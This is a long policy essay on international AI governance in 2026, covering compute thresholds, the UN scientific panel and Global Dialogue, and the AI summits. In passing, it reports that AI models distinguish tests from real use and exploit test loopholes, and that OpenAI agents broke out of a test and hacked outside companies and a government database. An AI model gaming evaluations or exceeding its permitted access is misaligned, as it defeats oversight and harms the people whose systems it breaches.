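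Oversight capacity could help most with factual disagreements. If more countries ran tests and recorded incidents, they would produce more evidence, some of it from places that researchers have neglected. But this would only resolve disagreements that come from ignorance. The United States, Britain and China have plenty of AI experts, who still disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

Even governments that agreed on the odds of a disaster could set different limits on risk. Suppose two governments think releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion. If one government expects $50 billion in benefits from the release and the other expects $5 billion, they will decide differently, and neither will have made a mistake. A government that counted only the damage inside its own borders would accept even more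 risk. Training programmes can't settle this disagreement. They might change a country's limit by raising the benefits it expects from AI, but there is no reason to think the limit would move closer to anyone else's.

States also disagree about who should decide whether a model is available. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that officials imposed and reversed the suspension at their own discretion, without any statutory process. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, now want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models. Capacity-building could help officials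 in other countries argue against such a decision, but it would give them no more power to reverse it. It might even sharpen the dispute, since a government that can evaluate a model itself has less reason to defer to Washington.

### Where governments and companies draw the line

Existing thresholds differ in what they measure as well as in how high they are.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What follows |
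|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ computing operations in training | The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified | The developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before release |
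| Companies' own frameworks | A dangerous capability, such as helping novices make weapons | The company adds safeguards or restricts the model |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | The provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm |

A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model would have duties for it under the European law but not under California's SB 53. Both thresholds have the advantage that a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed them, but neither measures danger directly. The EU treats its threshold as a presumption that a developer can contest, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change it. SB 53 puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

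Fixed compute thresholds go out of date quickly. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California had adopted its 10²⁶ threshold for identifying frontier models only in September 2025. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, most of its 2026 models fell below that threshold, though they could still be above the European one. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them could easily misclassify a model.

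Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Suppose that each year developers need only a fifth as much computing power as the year before to train an equally capable model. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below California's threshold, and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below Europe's too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer.

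Companies mostly avoid this problem by defining thresholds in terms of what a model can do, as many of them promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test for help with biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. This measures the danger much more directly than a count of operations does, but the developer chooses the test, runs it and decides what result is too high. The UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification.

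Executive Order 14409 gives the American government a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". Officials could update secret criteria quickly, and developers would find it harder to design models that fall just short of them. But other governments can't adopt a threshold they aren't allowed to see, or check whether the United States applies it evenly to American and foreign companies.

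China's binding rules of 2023 depend on a model's use and its influence on the public, so they can cover a modest chatbot with millions of users but may not cover a much more capable model that never leaves the laboratory. A non-binding Chinese framework from September 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, comes closer to Western concerns by listing loss of control and misuse of weapons knowledge among its risks. It would grade systems by where people use them, how capable they are and how widely they have spread, but it sets no threshold for computing power. A compromise between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would therefore not bring China's rules into line with the others.

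### What the scientific assessments can settle

Governments have backed two large scientific assessments in the hope of agreeing at least on the facts. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit of 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs a team of more than 30 writers, who have the final say over the text. Outside specialists review early drafts. A later draft goes to companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists China, India and Kenya among the nominating countries, but not the United States, although many researchers at American universities took part.

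The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader concerns to bodies such as the UN panel. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition addressed, so a government that cares most about discrimination will find little in it. The narrower scope makes the report more focused, but choosing it meant taking a side on which risks to study before assessing any evidence.

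The UN panel has a broader remit. Its preliminary report covers languages, children, jobs and democracy as well as loss of control. The panel's 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, review existing research instead of running experiments. They wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, and a full report is due in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the UN's climate panel spends six to seven years on each assessment, which allows much more review.

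Both assessments find safeguards inadequate. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary. Several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* highlights another finding, that technical safeguards are improving but people can still get around them.

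The UN panel puts more weight on who holds the information. Companies largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. That is a strong argument for building oversight capacity, but training alone would not be enough, because experts can't say much about a model they can't access.

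The agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, at least two other scientists worked on both, and the panel cites the earlier report. Still, the assessments seem to have some effect on which risks governments recognise. Experts at the July 2026 discussion described by Tanner and colleagues thought that international forums were converging on the same issues, partly because of these reports. They also noted that the safety report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law.

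Neither assessment recommends policy. At the United Nations briefing that launched the panel's report, a journalist asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. The question was topical because the American government had restored access to Fable 5 the night before. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, said that leaving policy to governments made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. This is probably the right choice for a body that needs the trust of both leading AI states. The panel can therefore help establish which risks exist and how likely they are, but it leaves questions of thresholds and authority to the governments that disagree about them.

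Some critics doubt that the panel is independent enough even for that. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which has its roots in technology wealth, supported its work. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report does not give the amounts or conditions of this support, or include declarations of interest by individual members. They add that the panel's secretariat is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate. They say none of this is evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN body that proposed the panel. Their demands, such as published declarations of interest and a committee to handle conflicts of interest, would be easy to meet.

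A more damaging criticism is that the panel smoothed over its members' disagreements, although its mandate was to document them. Ressa herself called the report "the minimum we all agree on". A minister can't learn from such a text how far scientists differ on the likelihood of losing control of AI. Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems. This criticism is less convincing, because much of the report deals with human rights, children and neglected languages, but they are right that the panel should explain how it chose its priorities.

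States disagree about who should assess the evidence as well as who should make decisions. They had already argued over what it meant for the panel to be independent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts, while the Global North strongly opposed any such influence.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

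The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people can act together without resolving disagreements like these. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein observed that people often agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about the reasons. For example, someone who believes animals have rights and someone who only wants healthy forests can both vote to protect an endangered species. People can also agree on an abstraction but disagree about specifics, as when they all endorse equality in a constitution and then disagree about what it requires. The UN's calls for "safe" AI are agreements of this second kind. Sunstein advises people who are stuck on an abstraction to try to agree on something more specific.

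Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They proposed that two divided camps of researchers, those who study AI's present harms and those who study its long-term dangers, cooperate on selected policy projects while keeping their own views. Governments are similarly divided over which risks matter. But a state that secretly breaks a limit on AI could gain a lead over its rivals, whereas a researcher who drops out of a joint project threatens nobody. The idea should therefore work best between states for measures that offer little reward for cheating.

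In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding make a similar proposal for states, which would cooperate in farming, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity without first agreeing on broad principles. They chose these fields partly because cooperation there raises few security concerns, so success would be weak evidence that governments could cooperate on frontier AI.

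### Measures that need no common threshold

At the safety session of the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 (*Thematic discussion 3*), Costa Rica's representative called for "minimal viable interoperability" before the next dialogue in 2027: shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in many languages. Countries would keep their own laws. Emergency contacts between governments belong on the same list.

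Incident reporting fits Sunstein's idea well. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into other companies, a government afraid of losing control of AI and one worried mainly about crime would both want to know, though for different reasons. They would have to agree on what to report, as California and New York have begun to do by coordinating their definitions of an AI incident. They would also need some idea of how serious an event must be, but a mistake there would do little harm. If the threshold is too low, officials read some unnecessary reports. It is harder to get companies and governments to report things that embarrass them.

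Common testing methods also let governments keep their own limits. Suppose a model completes 62 of 100 tasks in a test of laboratory skills. One country might restrict models that score above 50 and another might restrict those above 80, but both could use the result. They have to agree on what to test, which again raises the question of which risks count, but they can usually settle that by adding tests. A bigger obstacle is that the same word can refer to different requirements. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the Geneva session that transparency means an explainable model in one international standard, while the EU's AI Act requires evidence such as system logs. Infosys had tried to match such rules automatically with AI but found that this didn't work at the level of detail companies need. Japan has had more success comparing the G7's voluntary code for AI developers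 with Southeast Asia's framework by hand. Its representative reported far more similarities than gaps.

Emergency contacts require the least agreement. The United States and China can each decide what warrants a call without having to explain their theories of AI risk.

Halting a training run is much harder. Somebody has to order a particular developer to stop on a particular day, at great cost, while rivals may be catching up. Governments can't set aside their different concerns here, because those concerns lead to different decisions. A government worried about pathogens might stop a run when the model reached a certain score in biology. One worried about loss of control would care more about whether the model could deceive its developers, and one worried mainly about exclusion might not stop it at all. They would also disagree about when it was safe to restart.

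Governments that disagree about what makes AI dangerous could still agree on a limit to computing power. Several could ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, each for its own reasons, and some treaty proposals rely on limits of this kind. But once developers could build the same model with a fifth of the computing power, governments would have to decide whether to lower the limit and by how much, and they could hardly do that without saying what the limit was for. Anthropic's experience with California's threshold suggests that they would face this question within a year or two.

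## What the United Nations forums have produced

If cooperation on capacity-building leads governments towards shared safety rules, the effect should appear at the UN, where nearly every government has discussed both. The General Assembly adopted its main AI texts of 2024 by consensus. The first was adopted more than two years ago, which is long enough for a fair test, since governments negotiating on ozone went from joint research to promised cuts in two years.

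### A panel, a dialogue and a limit on both

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the two bodies promised in the Global Digital Compact, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to exchange experience and look for common approaches, but it does not write rules.

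The Assembly also provided for Dialogue sessions only in 2026 and 2027, each alongside an existing UN event, according to a clause that ITU reproduces. The panel has a three-year remit, so it could outlast the Dialogue, which is supposed to discuss its findings.

Safety was on the agenda from the start. The organisers grouped the resolution's subjects into four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. But the United Nations programme paired safe AI with the "interoperability and compatibility" of governments' approaches, which steered the safety discussion towards making different national rules work together rather than writing common ones.

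Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. This limit probably made consensus easier, but civilian and military AI are hard to separate. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, told delegates that the same models and chips had "moved onto the battlefield". An AI agent that can break into a bank's computers is also useful to an army, but the Dialogue can discuss only the attack on the bank, not the military use.

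The United States let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote, but six months later it objected strongly when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. The Assembly approved the 40 names in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, as reported in the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The first Global Dialogue

At the opening of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026, Guterres spoke of 193 nations stepping through the door together. Delegations from 163 UN member states (84%) attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. The United States took part at working level.

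Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI. He presumably meant discussions outside the General Assembly, because every member could take part in its 2024 resolutions on AI. Even so, the Dialogue reached many of the governments that were missing from the AI initiatives of the G7, the OECD and the early summits.

The consultations are the best evidence of what participants wanted, and in them only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) also describes a consensus that the process should continue after July, but bases this on just over 500 of about 1,500 submissions.

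A government can put computing power first and still want somebody to test the models it buys, so the ranking does not mean that governments oppose safety rules. Most have no frontier developer to regulate. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the results may not represent companies or civil society in general. But only governments can make binding agreements with one another, and two years after the Assembly's first AI resolution, their first priority still differed from that of most of the people advising them.

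In the opening speech, Guterres departed from the governments' order and put safety first among four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The next morning, the facilitator of the session on safe AI, from the UN's intellectual property agency, took a more modest position, saying that harmonising the rules was neither realistic nor entirely necessary. The facilitator compared AI governance to electrical plugs, since countries never agreed on one socket but travellers can still use their laptops abroad with adapters.

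The comparison works for countries that already have safety rules, since an adapter can connect two systems that are each safe. It works less well for a country with no rules or testers, because it has no system to connect. It also fits poorly with risks that cross borders. If one country's rules let a developer release a dangerous model, better paperwork between regulators won't protect other countries.

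Two proposals in the session went further. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, wanted countries to work towards recognising one another's tests, audits and certificates. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and led the session with her, wanted a shared baseline of good practice, so that each later Dialogue could measure the progress of companies and governments. Neither proposal led to a decision. There was little time for detail. According to the United Nations transcript, the moderator of the first panel allowed each speaker three minutes.

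At the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some outside experts found the talks abstract, but several were more positive. They thought the scientific panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. More than one considered the Dialogue the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

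### Where the co-chairs found agreement

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the Dialogue and published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN's digital technology office, ODET, reproduces those areas in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

1. AI can do a lot for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
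2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to make different approaches compatible.

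None of the co-chairs' four areas of agreement is a common test, a risk threshold or a duty on frontier developers. The four areas are the co-chairs' reading of two days of speeches, not a text that governments negotiated, so the omission does not show that delegations disagreed about safety standards. There was some support for common standards. At the close of the meeting, in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Tammsaar said that the safety session had discussed how science could inform safety rules, and mentioned "a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards".

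According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the summary to include red lines against mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, the use of AI for lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The four convergences include none of these prohibitions.

The work on protecting children comes closest to a safety rule. In Geneva, Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would release systems accessible to children only with child-specific testing and independent oversight. They would also stop their systems from generating sexual images of children and connect children in distress to human help. On the ladder of safety agreement, the testing promise is a duty with a clear trigger, although companies would be free not to make it. States and UN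 agencies also launched a coalition on children's rights and AI at the Dialogue, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*.

Capacity-building contributed little to this agreement. The leaders of the G7, all rich countries, had adopted similar commitments on children in June. Governments of every kind fear the same harm, and a company can keep its chatbot from harming children without falling behind in the race to build the most capable model. Rules for frontier training are harder to agree on because governments do not all fear the same harm from it, and a company that follows such rules could fall behind.

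The two leaders of the safety session, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, called for further measures before the next Dialogue. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they say developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They want the UN to draw up a common baseline from existing documents, such as the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. They also want a small group of countries to test AI products together under regulators' supervision, as already happens in finance.

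Those documents overlap a lot on principles, so a baseline should be fairly easy to assemble. Thresholds would be much harder, since the companies that signed up in Seoul each set their own. Still, a minister from a developing country was now publicly asking for thresholds and independent testing, which the Assembly's 2024 texts lacked.

### Frontier risk reaches the Security Council

By September 2026, AI had become a mainstream subject at the UN. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

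The two leading AI states clearly disagreed at the meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". He came close to rejecting spillover itself, because he accepted the talks only on condition that they lead no further. The Center, part of New York University, describes China as taking the opposite position.

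The main change since 2024 was that the danger had grown. OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies in July, and on the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that one had also got into a government database of health statistics. Industry leaders were also asking for a slower pace of development. Governments would have had strong reasons to discuss frontier safety that September even if the UN had never held a meeting on capacity-building.

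### Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported beforehand that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and planned no negotiated outcome. Military AI was again off the agenda.

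Although the summit was about safety, the document it issued, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, calls on governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Loss of control is now on the agenda of a meeting hosted by a small developing country, which is some progress since 2024, but what developers would have to do is still open.

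There is a good safety argument for funding capacity-building. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. More teams would limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack, regardless of what the large powers agreed.

Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models. This kind of help is the most likely of any discussed at the UN forums to produce spillover, because governments that share a computing centre need common rules on its use. But those rules would bind only the centre's users, not a company training a frontier model in California.

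At the summit, Guterres asked for something broader, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). On paper, independent oversight would take the UN to the top of the ladder, but Gill had said three days earlier that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own safety systems, so it is closer to a template than a shared rule.

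Guterres wanted member states to finish the framework within a year. After adopting the Global Digital Compact, governments took eleven months to pass a resolution setting up two bodies that cannot make rules. A framework on testing and oversight would raise harder questions, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so somebody else will have to press for it.

Two leaders suggested ways to enforce safety without waiting for the UN. Mottley agreed that a government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be a condition of the sale. A country could write that into its purchasing contracts now, if its officials knew what to ask for and the country could manage without the model afterwards. A market as small as Barbados may struggle to get such terms alone, but a group of buyers would have a better chance. French President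 Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

### The vote on Russia's draft

About a day later, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, split over a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-point draft. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft was meant to support the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It would also have the Assembly affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development. Most of this resembles what governments had accepted by consensus a year earlier.

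The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper report Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions, but 47 fits the committee's other results better because it brings the total to 183 countries, compared with 183 and 184 in the votes on sand storms and on trade. The press release and EconoTimes both date the vote to 25 November, but Russian media were already reporting the result late in the evening of the 24th, New York time, so the vote took place by then.

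Measured by votes alone, agreement on AI at the UN has weakened.

| Decision | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions 78/265 (led by the United States) and 78/311 (led by China) | March and July 2024 | Consensus |
| Resolution 79/325, creating the panel and the Dialogue | August 2025 | Consensus |
| Appointment of the panel's members | February 2026 | 117 to 2 |
| Russia's draft, in committee | November 2026 | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions |

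The reasons governments gave make the result less dramatic. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. The United Kingdom objected that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected more to the substance, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.

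Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing process. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using tricks to delay important decisions. The sponsors also did not want a few states or companies to monopolize AI, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026), a report for Russian state media. Russia had made a similar complaint in Geneva in July, when it also offered to share its experience of building language models. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI, using it and setting the rules.

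Other governments fit neither camp. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the mandates that the Assembly had given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. In September, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay had asked for a trust fund for this purpose.

A government could vote against the draft while supporting both capacity-building and safety rules. The committee was not voting on AI safety or choosing between the two. Some governments may have been reluctant to support a Russian proposal. Holding a vote was not unusual, since the committee decided 12 of its 13 texts that way. The General Assembly plenary was due to take up the draft in December.

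The 57 votes against are still hard to dismiss, because the drafts on trade and on sand storms each drew only three. In November 2026, 104 governments opposed or declined to support a text about AI for development, the subject that those who expect spillover count on being easy. It is not obvious that governments arguing over who leads this work, and in which forum, are getting better at handling harder subjects.

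### Participation, capacity and conduct

Participation is the UN's clear success. In 2024, 118 countries belonged to none of the leading AI initiatives outside the UN, and two years later 163 sent delegations to Geneva. This success is less secure than it looks, because poorer countries may struggle to pay for the next meeting, and the United States takes part but opposes most of the forms the process might take.

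It is much less clear that countries have gained capacity. UN agencies used the Dialogue to launch an expanded catalogue of their AI projects. According to a UNESCO official's summary, it lists 623 capacity-building initiatives from 66 UN bodies, of which only 87 involve more than one body. They include 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but training and reports on outcomes together total just 152. The catalogue shows what agencies offer but doesn't show what any ministry has learned to do. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN network on AI capacity-building, but in July the network was only about to start operating.

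The UN forums have achieved little on the third test, changing dangerous conduct. No developer has had to test, delay or withhold a model because of the Dialogue or the Bridgetown summit. The forums could still have an indirect effect if national regulators act on the panel's findings, but that effect would be hard to trace and has had little time to occur.

Frontier safety moved up the UN's agenda between 2024 and 2026, after governments had agreed on capacity-building. This order fits the spillover theory, but the main causes were probably AI incidents, warnings from the industry and the scientific panel. The panel is the strongest evidence for the theory, because governments created it through the same Compact that promised help to developing countries, and some of them might not have accepted a body concerned only with frontier risk.

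Barbados and Costa Rica are also encouraging examples, since both are smaller countries that pushed for safety once they had a prominent role. But neither waited for computing power or training before doing so. Their behaviour suggests that giving countries a voice can build support for safety rules, though it does not show that technical help does.

### What to expect in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea will chair it, and it will draw on the panel's next annual report. The meeting coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, at which governments could decide whether the Dialogue continues.

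Expectations are higher this time. The new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The article identifies the forum's wide membership as the main difficulty, because it gives the forum legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder. At the end of the Geneva meeting, Tammsaar passed on a challenge to return in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles.

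A common format for reporting AI incidents would be a realistic commitment of that kind, because governments could adopt it without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. It would also test spillover better than another statement on the AI divide. If governments adopted the format and companies began reporting incidents they would otherwise have kept secret, the UN process would have changed conduct for the first time. Guterres's deadline for the risk framework falls about six months later, and by then the Dialogue will have held its last promised session.

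## What the AI summits and China's new organisation have produced

At the UN, governments agreed on capacity-building first and came to frontier safety later. The AI summits began with safety. Britain started the series in 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most capable models, and later hosts added growth, access and development. The four summit declarations give some idea of whether safety stays on the agenda as more topics and participants are added. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) starts from development and, unlike the UN forums and the summits, has its own treaty.

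### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The number of countries signing the summit declarations roughly tripled in just over two years, but the first and last declarations were the only ones that the United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
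| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Probably 89 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley Park, governments acknowledged that AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade highlighted at the time. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* reported that both leading AI states signed the declaration. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments also affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. They encouraged developers to be open about how they would prevent "misuse and issues of control". Governments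 had therefore jointly named loss of control as an AI risk by 2023, but they set no threshold.

Development was also on the agenda from the start. The signatories, who included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity.

The Seoul summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers, and China signed neither. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders wanted cooperation to bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries. The ministers' text went further on safety than any other summit text. The ministers agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit,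 in France.

France called its meeting an "AI Action Summit", and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) reports that 60 of the more than 100 countries present signed a 799-word statement, and criticises it for doing almost nothing to make AI safer. On safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their first priority was to reduce digital divides by making AI more accessible.

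The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* quotes the British government's complaint that the text failed to "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

The New Delhi summit was the fourth and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Early reports said the summit's declaration had 88 endorsements, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, divided into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported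 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and international organisations. The figures are consistent if three more countries joined and the EU was one of the two organisations, so the final total is probably 91.

According to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), they included the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The headline of NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* adds Russia.

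Governments opened the declaration with its strongest line on development, saying that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The declaration deals with safety mainly in one of its seven pillars, on secure and trusted systems. The other pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. None of the seven headings refers to catastrophic harm.

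People discussed catastrophic harm in New Delhi, but at a side event. Jaan Tallinn called there for laboratories to slow their race towards superintelligence, according to Digital Watch. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued for capacity-building on safety grounds, saying that developing countries need help early enough to build safeguards into AI systems before using them widely.

### What became of the Seoul pledges

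Sixteen AI companies also made voluntary commitments at Seoul. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* summarises them as continuous risk assessment, thresholds for acceptable risk and greater transparency. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

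It is fairly easy to check whether a company has published a framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. That is fewer than the 16 original signatories, and some of the 12 may not have been among them. But the count would also miss a signatory that published its framework in 2024 and did not update it in 2025. Many of the signatories seem to have kept this part of the promise, some of them late.

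The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check. The UN's scientific panel found that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their thresholds. But each company sets its own threshold and runs its own tests, so it could reinterpret a bad result and release the model, and nobody outside the company would know.

Governments did worse. The Paris summit ended without a common threshold, and the European and Californian thresholds still differ by a factor of ten.

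Of everything the summits produced, the company commitments are the most likely to have changed how developers behave. They came from a meeting with a narrow agenda and didn't require states to agree on a threshold. This supports the safety-first camp's view that dealing directly with frontier developers is valuable, but the companies kept control of what their promises meant.

### Whether wider participation weakened safety

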